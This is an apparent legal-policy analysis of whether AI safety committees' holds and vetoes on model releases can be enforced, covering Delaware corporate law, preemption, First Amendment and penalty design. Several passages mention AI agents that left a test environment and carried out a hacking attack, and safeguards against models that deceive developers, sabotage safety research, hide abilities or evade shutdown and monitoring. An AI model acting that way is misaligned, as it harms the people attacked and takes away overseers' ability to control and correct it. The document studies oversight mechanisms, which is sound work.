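The leading dispute concerned the investment bank Moelis & Company. In 2014, shortly before going public, the bank signed an agreement that required its founder's approval for 18 categories of decision, covering most of what a board does. A pension fund that owned shares sued in 2023. In 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery held the approval rights invalid because they took away too much of the directors' judgment. It also rejected a term that entitled the founder's nominees to seats on board committees. The American Bar Association's *Annual Survey of Judicial Developments* (2025) covers a second 2024 ruling,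 *Wagner v. BRP*, against blocking rights in another shareholder agreement.

Delaware's legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18). A company may now sign a contract with a current or future shareholder in which it agrees to get approval from a named person or body before it acts. The company must get something in return, and the contract can't contain anything that would be unlawful in a charter.

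In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the *Moelis* ruling, but only because the pension fund had sued too late. Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling* explains that the fund had three years to sue and waited nine. The delay would not have mattered if the stockholders agreement had been void. According to O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026), in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund*, an arrangement is void only if the company had no lawful way to achieve the same thing. Reed Smith's *Moelis reversed stockholders agreement adopted in violation of DGCL was voidable* notes that Moelis could have done so through its charter.

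According to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis* (2026), the court did not decide the main question of whether the approval rights were valid, and it did not address the substance of section 122(18).

OpenAI's contract with its nonprofit looks fairly safe under these rules because the nonprofit is a shareholder and the contract can require the SSC's approval. If the contract dates from the restructuring in October 2025, a shareholder would have until about October 2028 to challenge it. A contract that gave the same veto to a panel of scientists who own no shares would not fit section 122(18) and would be the arrangement most open to challenge.

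A veto written into the charter would be safer still, because section 141(a) expressly allows it. But the charter has to spell out the veto, because in *Seavitt v. N-Able* (2024) the Court of Chancery refused to let a charter bring in the terms of a private agreement merely by referring to it.

A veto created by statute is different, because Delaware can change its own corporation law and Congress can override it. Directors also have no authority to break other laws. A bank's board, for example, can't take deposits without a licence, and nobody thinks that rule violates section 141(a). Management could reply that a licence limits what the company does, whereas a safety committee changes how the company makes decisions. That argument is weak against a federal statute but much stronger against one passed by a state other than Delaware.

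### California's power over a Delaware company

Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state where a company is incorporated governs relations among its directors, officers and shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California but are incorporated in Delaware.

In *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005), an investor relied on a California statute that gave some shareholders of certain out-of-state companies a separate vote on mergers. That vote would have let the investor block a deal. The Delaware Supreme Court applied only Delaware law and said the Constitution normally requires this.

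California's courts have been less strict. In 1982 an appeals court there let the state impose its rules for electing directors on a Utah company that did most of its business in California. In *Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012), another appeals court applied California law to a claim by a Delaware company's chief executive, who said the board had forced him out for reporting possible crimes. The court reasoned that retaliation against a whistleblower affects the public as well as the company. A state could make the same argument for protecting committee members from dismissal.

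California also tried to regulate boards directly. A 2018 law required listed companies based in the state to have a minimum number of women directors, and a 2020 law set a similar requirement for people from underrepresented groups. A Los Angeles court struck down both laws in 2022, and in 2023 a federal court also ruled against the 2020 law. These rulings rested on equality law, so they don't settle whether California may regulate a Delaware company's board. A safety committee law that didn't classify people by sex or race would avoid the problem that defeated these laws.

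The state's best argument is that a release affects the public and therefore isn't an internal affair. A developer would answer that rules on who sits on a committee and who may remove its members are clearly internal. A binding veto with protected members is the power most open to this challenge, since it needs rules on both membership and removal. California could reduce the risk by regulating the release itself, for example by forbidding sales in the state unless a committee that meets certain standards has approved the model. The company could then organise its board as it liked and sell the model elsewhere without that approval.

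### Effects on other states

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Courts infer from this power that states may not discriminate against trade with other states or burden it excessively, a limit known as the dormant commerce clause.

*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) made it harder to challenge a state law over its effects on business in other states. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures, and nearly all the pork eaten there comes from other states. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the producers' challenge and rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere. However, four of the nine justices would have let the producers try to prove that the burden on trade was excessive.

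A state could probably require committee approval before a developer sells access to customers in that state, even if most developers would then delay the launch everywhere. A state law that forbade a release nationwide would be legally much riskier, because it would regulate transactions with no connection to the state.

Open weights are the difficult case because a developer can refuse to serve Californian accounts but can't stop people from sending weights published in Texas to California. A state hold or veto on open weights would therefore apply nationwide in practice, and a developer could argue that this places an excessive burden on interstate commerce. The state would reply that weights published elsewhere can harm Californians just as easily.

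### Preemption by federal law

Under preemption, Congress can displace state law expressly or by passing a law that conflicts with it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, December 2026) still described states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

The leading House bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its July text, the latest available in full, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two main authors, the clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

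The July wording would probably stop states from imposing the mildest duties but might still let them give a safety committee the strongest power, a veto. It would probably bar a comply-or-explain rule, because such a rule requires disclosure about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. It would probably also bar an override notice, because the text covers reports of any event in a model's release that bears on its potential for catastrophic harm. But the auditing clause covers approval by someone "other than its developer", so a state could arguably still give a veto to a committee inside the developer. A veto for a parent organisation's committee, like the SSC, would be less secure, because a court might treat the parent as someone other than the developer.

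A developer could still argue that a state veto conflicts with the federal scheme. The bill would require each large developer to publish how it decides whether to deploy a model, which suggests Congress meant to leave that decision to the developer. The advocacy group ARI criticised the bill for leaving the decision to developers. It also objected that the preemption would start immediately and never expire, while the federal system of outside assessors would take years to set up.

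Courts are more likely to uphold the agreements behind the SSC, because the July text preserves generally applicable state law that doesn't target AI developers, and the attorneys general acted under their ordinary powers over charities.

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised text with "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text had not appeared by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not yet agreed to the changes and that she might go ahead without him. Under a floor, a state veto would probably survive, but courts would have to decide what counts as stricter. For example, a state law with a veto but no outside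 audit would be stricter than the federal law in one respect and weaker in another.

Other proposals go further. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a provision in the June draft that would bar state laws on how developers build models, including what they do before deployment, for three years. That could also remove a state hold or veto. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed in October that independent auditors verify a developer's safeguards before release. A statute based on that proposal could coexist with state committees unless it provided otherwise.

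The executive branch has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to sue states over these laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that some state AI laws are "impliedly preempted" if they conflict with a federal scheme. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no such authority (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). EPIC has the better argument, because an executive order or policy statement can displace state law only if a statute or the Constitution supports it. But no court has decided the question. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's AI law, and the state rewrote it before a judge could rule.

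### Is releasing a model speech?

The First Amendment limits what the government can do, so it doesn't stop a company from giving its own committee a veto. It could apply to a law that makes the committee's refusal binding, because the state would then be enforcing the refusal.

The closest precedents for open weights are two cases about encryption. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that a mathematician could publish the source code of his encryption program without an export licence. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case but never reheard it, so the ruling isn't binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that the government may have more room to regulate what the code does when someone runs it.

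A developer would argue that researchers share their work by publishing weights, just as programmers do by publishing source code. The government would reply that programmers can read source code but nobody can read billions of weights, and that the committee imposes a hold because of what the weights do on a computer. The government's argument is probably stronger in a dispute over a model that breaks into networks, and weaker if the committee objects to what a model tells people. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied demanding scrutiny to a ban on training terrorist groups because the ban depended on what people said, but it upheld the ban.

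A model that stays on the developer's servers raises the separate question of whether its answers are speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to display as expression. A developer could argue that training a model to answer in a certain way is similar. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that a platform might have less protection if it left such choices to an AI tool.

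A mother sued Character.AI over her son's suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of the case, that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court considered the ruling, and whether model output is speech remains an open question.

### Holds and vetoes as prior restraints

If a release is speech, an order that stops it in advance is a prior restraint, which courts distrust more than a penalty afterwards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a man who had shown a film without submitting it to the state's censors. It held that a censorship system must have these safeguards:

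- The censor has to go to court and prove that the film is unprotected.
- Any restraint before the court rules must be brief and only preserve the status quo.
- The court must decide promptly.

Six years later, in a case about obscene pictures seized by customs officers, the court read time limits into the law. The government had 14 days to start proceedings, and the court hearing them had 60 days to finish.

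Those limits would give the committee plenty of time in the worked case. If it ordered a hold on day −5, the state would have until day 9 to go to court, and the judge would have until day 69 to decide. A release on day 69 would cost the developer $1.38 billion. A court might well demand a faster decision for a commercial product, but a two-week hold isn't obviously too long even under *Freedman*.

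The hold is vulnerable to challenge because nobody has to go to court during the first 14 days or the 14-day extension. If *Freedman* applied, the law would have to require the state to file a case soon after the committee ordered the hold. A binding veto is far more vulnerable because it has no end date and leaves the developer to seek a remedy.

The best defence of both powers is that *Freedman* doesn't apply. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld a permit system for large events in parks without requiring *Freedman*'s safeguards, because the permit rules had nothing to do with what people said there. The rules still needed clear standards and access to a court. A hold based on a model's ability to attack computers looks more like a park permit than film censorship. A veto over whatever seems unsafe looks more like censorship, because committee members could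 use it against opinions they dislike. A veto is useful because it lets members refuse a model that has passed its tests, but that freedom also makes the veto harder to defend in court.

### Forced explanations

A comply-or-explain rule lets management release a model but forces it to speak. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to duties to speak, so the government must prove a compelling interest and use narrow means. *Zauderer* (1985) created an exception for advertising, which lets a state require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the duty is reasonable and not too burdensome.

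*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) shows the limits of the exception. California had required clinics that opposed abortion to tell patients where to get one. The Supreme Court held that the required information was controversial and did not concern the clinics' own services.

The closest cases come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The same year, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that companies assess and report whether their online services might expose children to harmful content. The court held that the duty to write those reports compelled speech even though the reports were confidential.

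A developer could argue that its explanation for rejecting a safety warning is just as much an opinion on a controversial subject. The state would answer that the explanation concerns the developer's own product, as a medicine label does, and not what other people may say online. American securities law also has a comply-or-explain rule, which requires listed companies to disclose whether their audit committee includes a financial expert and, if not, why not. In March 2026, a federal judge in California refused to suspend a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI had challenged the law partly as compelled speech.

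The state's argument is strong for the factual parts of the explanation, which are what the committee recommended, what management has done in the meantime and when it will finish the repair. It is weak for management's account of which findings it disputes and why, because that is opinion. A careful statute would put the requirement to give that opinion in a separate clause, so that a court could strike it down and leave the rest. If it did, customers would lose the most informative part of the explanation but would still learn that the committee had objected.

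An override notice is less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge because it consists mostly of facts and goes only to a regulator. After *NetChoice v. Bonta*, though, a duty to write down opinions about risk won't survive such a challenge just because the opinions are kept confidential.

### Giving public power to a private committee

A binding veto would give legal force to decisions by people who hold no public office. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and representatives of the miners set working hours for the whole industry. In 1928, it had rejected a Seattle rule that required a home for elderly poor people to get the consent of its neighbours, who could refuse for selfish reasons or for no reason.

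Congress can still use private bodies if a public authority supervises them. The court upheld a later coal law under which private boards proposed prices and a federal commission approved them. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a similar arrangement for telephone subsidies, in which a private company does the calculations and a federal agency makes the final decision.

*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) is the case most useful to a developer. FINRA, a private body that regulates stockbrokers, wanted to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A federal appeals court held that this was probably unconstitutional, because expulsion could put the firm out of business before any public official looked at the case. A committee's veto of a company's main product could have a similar effect.

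The best counterargument is that a safety committee regulates only its own company, whereas the coal producers were regulating their competitors. Quality control units in drug factories have rejected their own companies' products under federal rules for decades, so an in-house committee would probably survive a challenge. A neutral expert or conciliation board with final say is more open to challenge because it would impose an outsider's decision on the company. Letting a regulator review that decision within days would remove most of the legal risk.

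The FRONTIER Act's July text avoids the problem by not letting private assessors make the final decision. An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and only the secretary can suspend the model.

### Fair procedure

The developer is also entitled to due process, meaning a fair procedure before or soon after the state takes away something valuable. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and the public interest. In an emergency, the state can act first and hold the hearing later. In 1950, the Supreme Court allowed the FDA to seize a food supplement without a prior hearing because the company could contest the seizure afterwards.

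The decision-makers must also be impartial. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), the court disqualified a state board of self-employed optometrists from judging optometrists who worked for a rival chain, because the board's members stood to gain the chain's customers. A committee member with shares in a competing developer would create the same problem.

A law would therefore need a definition of unacceptable risk, written reasons, a rule against conflicts of interest and quick access to someone who can reverse the decision. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are a useful model:

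1. The secretary can issue a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. It lapses after 45 days at the latest.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to justify the order.
3. A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs new findings.
4. A federal court in Washington can review the final order.

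The bill would not let a court review a provisional order on ordinary grounds until the final order is issued, although a developer could still bring a constitutional claim. If courts came to treat a release as speech, this delay in review could conflict with *Freedman*.

The earlier design for a 14-day hold requires reasons, an end date and outside approval for long extensions, so it should satisfy due process. A binding veto needs these safeguards and an appeal to a court or regulator. If the reviewer could reverse a clearly mistaken refusal, the veto would be less absolute, but courts would be more likely to uphold it.

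### The European Union

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects both expression and the freedom to run a business, but it allows proportionate limits on them. European courts would therefore judge a hold mainly by whether a milder measure would work as well. EU law routinely requires companies to explain their decisions. For example, accounting law requires listed companies to explain any departure from the corporate governance code that applies to them.

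Protecting committee members from dismissal would probably be easier too. EU law forbids companies to dismiss a data protection officer for doing the job. In *Leistritz* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice let Germany go further and require a serious reason for any dismissal, as long as the rule doesn't undermine the officer's duties.

The main obstacle is the division of power between the EU and its member states. The AI Act sets common rules for the whole market, so a single country that required a committee veto before release would probably create an unlawful barrier to trade. The EU itself could add the requirement to the Act. The *Meroni* ruling of 1958 bars EU institutions from handing broad discretion over their own powers to private bodies, but a company's committee would be deciding on the company's own product.

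### The powers ranked by legal risk

The table ranks the powers from lowest legal risk to highest, assuming a law that applies to every covered developer. This order differs from the order of strength. A veto that the full board can override is stronger than comply-or-explain but legally safer, because the company itself can still approve the release and nobody has to publish an opinion. A federal law avoids the challenges based on the internal affairs doctrine, the commerce clause and preemption. A binding veto that a company writes into its own charter is low-risk under either state or federal law.

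| Power | Risk in a federal law | Risk in a state law | Main challenge | Basis for the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Very low | Low | Internal affairs | Inference |
| Veto that the full board can override | Low | Low to moderate | Internal affairs | Inference from *VantagePoint*, which concerned a shareholder vote |
| Override notice | Low to moderate | Moderate | Compelled speech | Decided for reports on children's online safety, inference for AI |
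| Comply-or-explain | Moderate | Moderate to high | Compelled speech | Decided for social media in *X Corp.*, inference for AI |
| Suspensory hold | Moderate, higher for open weights | Moderate to high | Prior restraint | *Freedman* safeguards decided, their application to models inference |
| Binding veto | High without an appeal, moderate with one | High | Prior restraint and private delegation | Limits on private power decided, their application to an in-house committee inference |

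## What can be done when a developer releases a model anyway

If a developer releases a model despite a valid hold or veto, someone needs the right to sue, and the court needs a remedy that will still work by the time it hears the case.

### Who can sue

A committee is part of a company, so it normally can't sue in its own name. A board can authorise a committee to sue in the company's name, and a safety law could give every safety committee that authority, with a budget for its own lawyers. Without its own lawyers, the committee would have to ask management's lawyers to sue management.

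Individual members may have a better chance. California allows any director of a charity incorporated there to sue over a breach of its charitable trust. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that a director who loses the seat during the lawsuit can continue it. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so its directors may not be able to use this rule. A safety law could copy the rule so that a board couldn't end a lawsuit by removing the member who brought it.

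Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue for the civil penalties. Shareholders might sue if the release violated a veto provision in the company's charter, but most would have no reason to until something went wrong, because an early release usually makes them money.

People injured by an attack can sue for negligence and use the committee's written refusal as evidence. A hospital that only fears an attack would struggle to show a federal court that it faces a real and imminent injury. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. Such lawsuits could compensate victims but would rarely stop a release.

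### Who is bound by OpenAI's agreement with California

The California Attorney General signed the memorandum only with OpenAI's nonprofit, so neither the commercial company nor the SSC has agreed to let the San Francisco Superior Court settle disputes under the memorandum.

If the commercial company releases a model that the SSC has halted, the attorney general could ask the court to make the nonprofit keep its promise, by enforcing its contract with the company or using its power to remove the company's directors. Customers could keep using the model in the meantime. The attorney general would probably have to rely on another law to get an order against the company itself. The California Attorney General based the November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, which names both the nonprofit and the company, on the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws.

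The nonprofit could also sue the company for breach of contract. But the nonprofit's board would normally make that decision, and most of its directors also sit on the company's board.

The memorandum sets no penalty for ignoring the SSC, but it reserves all of the attorney general's rights and makes his acceptance of the restructuring depend on the accuracy of what OpenAI told him. He could threaten to reopen the matter, but a judge would hesitate to undo a restructuring that investors have relied on for more than a year. It would be simpler to amend the memorandum so that the company is a party and agrees in advance to an emergency order if it releases a model against the SSC's decision.

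### What each remedy can still achieve

| Remedy | Before release | After release on the developer's servers | After publication of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency court order | Prevents the release | Stops further use | Stops the developer from sharing more copies |
| Withdrawal or recall | Not needed | Ends access within hours, but can't undo an attack | Fails for copies the developer can't trace |
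| Daily penalty | Discourages the release | Gives the developer a reason to withdraw the model quickly | Has little effect, because the developer can't end the harm |
| Surrender of profits | Makes the release less attractive | Takes back the gain, if a court can calculate it | Recovers little if the weights were free |
| Sanctions on officers | Give executives a personal reason to wait | Give them a reason to obey an order | Punish them, but don't help victims |

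Withdrawing a hosted model is technically easy. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 on the day the government's letter arrived. Published weights are harder to withdraw because a court order binds the developer and those who act with it, but not everyone who has downloaded them. In 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating. A court could order a large hosting company to delete a model, but it couldn't find the copies on private computers or reach most of those abroad.

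A daily penalty also makes little sense for open weights, since the developer can't end the violation by obeying. One large penalty for publishing would be clearer, but an order issued before publication is far more useful than either penalty.

### How to get an order in time

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A federal judge considers four questions before granting one at an early stage of a case:

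- Is the plaintiff likely to win?
- Would the plaintiff probably suffer irreparable harm without the order?
- Would the order hurt the defendant more than its absence would hurt the plaintiff?
- Is the order in the public interest?

In the worked case, a judge would have to compare a possible $5 billion attack with a certain loss of $20 million a day. The developer would call experts to testify that its monitoring works, and the judge couldn't settle that question in three days.

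A statute can make the judge's job much easier. If it forbids any release without the committee's written approval, the plaintiff only has to show that the approval is missing. If it also expressly authorizes injunctions and a public authority shows that it will probably win, a California court will presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the developer. The developer can rebut that presumption by showing that the injunction would cause it grave or irreparable harm. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties.

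The FRONTIER Act removes even more of the test for a court order. Under the July 2026 text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a court would have to order a developer to comply with an emergency order if the developer had broken it or was about to. The government would not have to prove irreparable harm.

Federal rules generally require a private plaintiff seeking an injunction to post security, which compensates the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. In the worked case, full security for a 14-day order would be $280 million. A judge can set a lower amount, but few victims or committee members could afford even $28 million. The federal government doesn't have to post security, so a public authority should be able to bring the case on the committee's behalf.

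If nobody gets an order before launch, a lawsuit can take months to file. California's attorney general announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November, 126 days after the attack ended. In that time the developer in the worked case would earn about $2.5 billion.

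### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose the committee would have approved the model on day 30, but management releases it on day 0. At $20 million a day, the developer gains $600 million by releasing early. The table compares this gain with the highest penalties in current law and in two bills before Congress, assuming that the authorities always catch the developer and impose the maximum.

| Penalty | Total for 30 days | Gain left to the developer |
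|---|---|---|
| SB 53, $1 million for one violation | $1 million | $599 million |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary duties, $1 million a day | $30 million | $570 million |
| AI Kill Switch Act, ordinary duties, $2 million a day | $60 million | $540 million |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order, $10 million a day | $300 million | $300 million |
| AI Kill Switch Act, emergency order, $20 million a day | $600 million | 0 |

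No authority catches every violation, so the penalty has to be larger than the gain. Let g be the developer's daily gain, p the chance that it has to pay, and f the daily penalty. The developer expects to pay p × f a day, so the early release stops being profitable when

f ≥ g / p

If a developer gains $20 million a day from the release and the chance of enforcement is 50%, the penalty has to be at least $40 million a day to offset the gain. If the chance is 20%, it has to be at least $100 million a day. Even the highest penalty in the table would be too low unless enforcement were certain.

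The required daily penalty is higher still if it starts only when an official issues an order. If the order arrives on day 10, the developer pays for 20 days but gains for 30, so with a 50% chance of enforcement the daily penalty must be $60 million. A law should therefore count the penalty from the day of release.

Making the developer surrender its profits isn't enough by itself, because a developer that has a chance of keeping the money still expects to gain. Combined with a penalty, though, it lowers the amount needed to

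f ≥ g × (1 − p) / p

With a 20% chance of enforcement, that is $80 million a day instead of $100 million.

How violations are counted can matter more than the penalty for each one. California's suit against OpenAI seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), and the Associated Press reports that the state also wants the company to give up profits from the practices in question. At that rate, 240,000 violations would cost $600 million. A California appeals court accepted a count of more than 240,000 violations in 2022, when it upheld penalties of $302 million, or $1,250 per violation, against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants. But a single model release might count as only one violation. SB 53 doesn't say whether each day or each customer counts separately,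 and a new law should specify this.

The formula leaves out reputation, future lawsuits and the fear of prison, which all make an early release less attractive. It also treats the daily gain as known. A company that expects to win the whole market by launching first might accept almost any fine, and a start-up close to bankruptcy has little to lose. Sanctions on officers are useful in these cases, because a prison sentence falls on the chief executive and not on investors. Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone who wilfully breaks an emergency order, or directs someone else to break it, could face up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

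### Companies that closed mergers early

American merger law sets small penalties for acting before a waiting period ends. In 2025, a company that completed a deal or took control of the business it was buying during that period could face a civil penalty of up to $53,088 a day. At that rate, the developer in the worked case would pay about $1.6 million for 30 days.

The record settlement, in January 2025, was $5.6 million. The oil companies XCL and Verdun were buying a third, EP Energy, for about $1.4 billion. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that for 94 days the buyers controlled important parts of EP's business before they were allowed to, and halted some of its drilling. The penalty was about 0.4% of the purchase price.

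Most merging companies still wait for government review. They probably care less about the fine than about the government's power to ask a court to break up the merger, and their lenders and lawyers would be reluctant to close an illegal deal. An AI developer, by contrast, can launch a finished model from its own servers without anyone else's help.

In August 2021 the American gene-sequencing company Illumina completed its roughly $8 billion purchase of Grail, which makes a blood test for cancer, while the European Commission was still investigating the deal. The Commission prohibited the deal in 2022 and in July 2023 fined Illumina €432 million, close to the legal maximum of 10% of its turnover. It found that Illumina had weighed a possible fine against the large fee it would owe if the deal fell through, and had also considered the profit it could make even if it later had to sell Grail.

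In September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had never had the power to review the deal. Grail had no sales in Europe, and the countries that had asked the Commission to investigate couldn't have reviewed the deal under their own laws. The Commission then withdrew its decisions, including the fine.

Illumina's calculation is strong evidence that a well-advised company will weigh a penalty against what it gains by breaking the rule. The case also shows that a large fine is useless without a firm legal basis, and fines under new AI laws are particularly at risk of lacking one. Unlike a developer that has published a model's weights, Illumina could undo its action, and it did so by separating from Grail in June 2024.

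### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

One early dispute over SB 53 concerned a release that the developer's own safety rules had allegedly forbidden. In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as its first model with High capability in cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of omitting safeguards that its framework required at that level. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

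OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy in this model. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

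The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty or lawsuit over the release appears to have become public since. The office may have found no violation, may still be investigating or may never have investigated.

The critics have a reasonable case, because a company that finds its own rule ambiguous can clarify it before the launch instead of afterwards. But OpenAI's reading can't be dismissed, and a judge would have to decide what an internal policy meant and whether a model was autonomous. The judge would have a much easier question to answer if the framework required the committee's signed approval.

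### Government powers to stop a model

A government order could stop a release even if the committee had no enforceable veto. One such power is already law in Europe, and four American proposals would create others.

Under article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It can do this to enforce the developer's duties under the Act or to address a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation. The Act calls this a request, but under article 101 the Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, the same as the gain in the worked case. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

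The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to be able to shut their models down. The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown only after a "covered incident". This could be a model evading a shutdown, hiding from monitoring, escaping control, or unintentionally killing at least ten people or causing $100 million in damage. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime.

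In the worked case, the secretary couldn't stop the launch because no incident has occurred yet. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so OpenAI could have argued that it didn't cover the Hugging Face attack. The government could reply that the agents had left the test environment. The bill covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service or similar channel, so it may not cover a developer that only publishes weights.

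The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could apply before a launch, because the commerce secretary would need to find only an "imminent catastrophic risk". The definition of that risk includes help with a cyber weapon that isn't publicly available, if more than $1 billion in damage is a foreseeable and material risk. The bypass in the worked case might qualify. An order would also cover later versions of the model and, by default, new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid the order by renaming the model. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the same grounds. This would rule out another letter like the one that stopped Fable 5 if the government relied on such a risk.

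The Senate draft with a power to block models comes from talks between Ted Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. It would also give developers a duty of care, requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm. The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of those steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan reports that companies could challenge a decision to block a model in federal court.

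Under Anthropic's draft bill, only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, according to Baker Botts. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The judge's review protects developers from a hasty or political order, but the government could not halt a model until the judge agreed.

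| Power | Who decides | Highest known penalty for disobeying | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of homeland security | $20 million a day | Introduced in July, not passed |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | $10 million a day, and prison for wilful violations | Introduced in July, under revision |
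| Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar proposal | The government, details unsettled | Not public | No text published by mid-September |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Not public | Private draft in November |

Like Warner's bill, the two House bills will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them first. But Crowell & Moring expects Ted Lieu, the Democrat behind the AI Kill Switch Act, to keep pushing for that bill.

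None of the published texts or accounts gives a safety committee's refusal any legal effect, so a secretary or judge would have to establish the danger again, perhaps within three days. Congress could shorten this step by letting a written refusal justify a temporary order of, say, ten days. In the worked case, the committee would send its refusal to the Commerce Department on day −5, and the department would issue the order before launch. The department's own testers would then have until about day 5 to decide whether to ask for a longer order. For a model with open weights, the order would have to remain in force until the testers finished.
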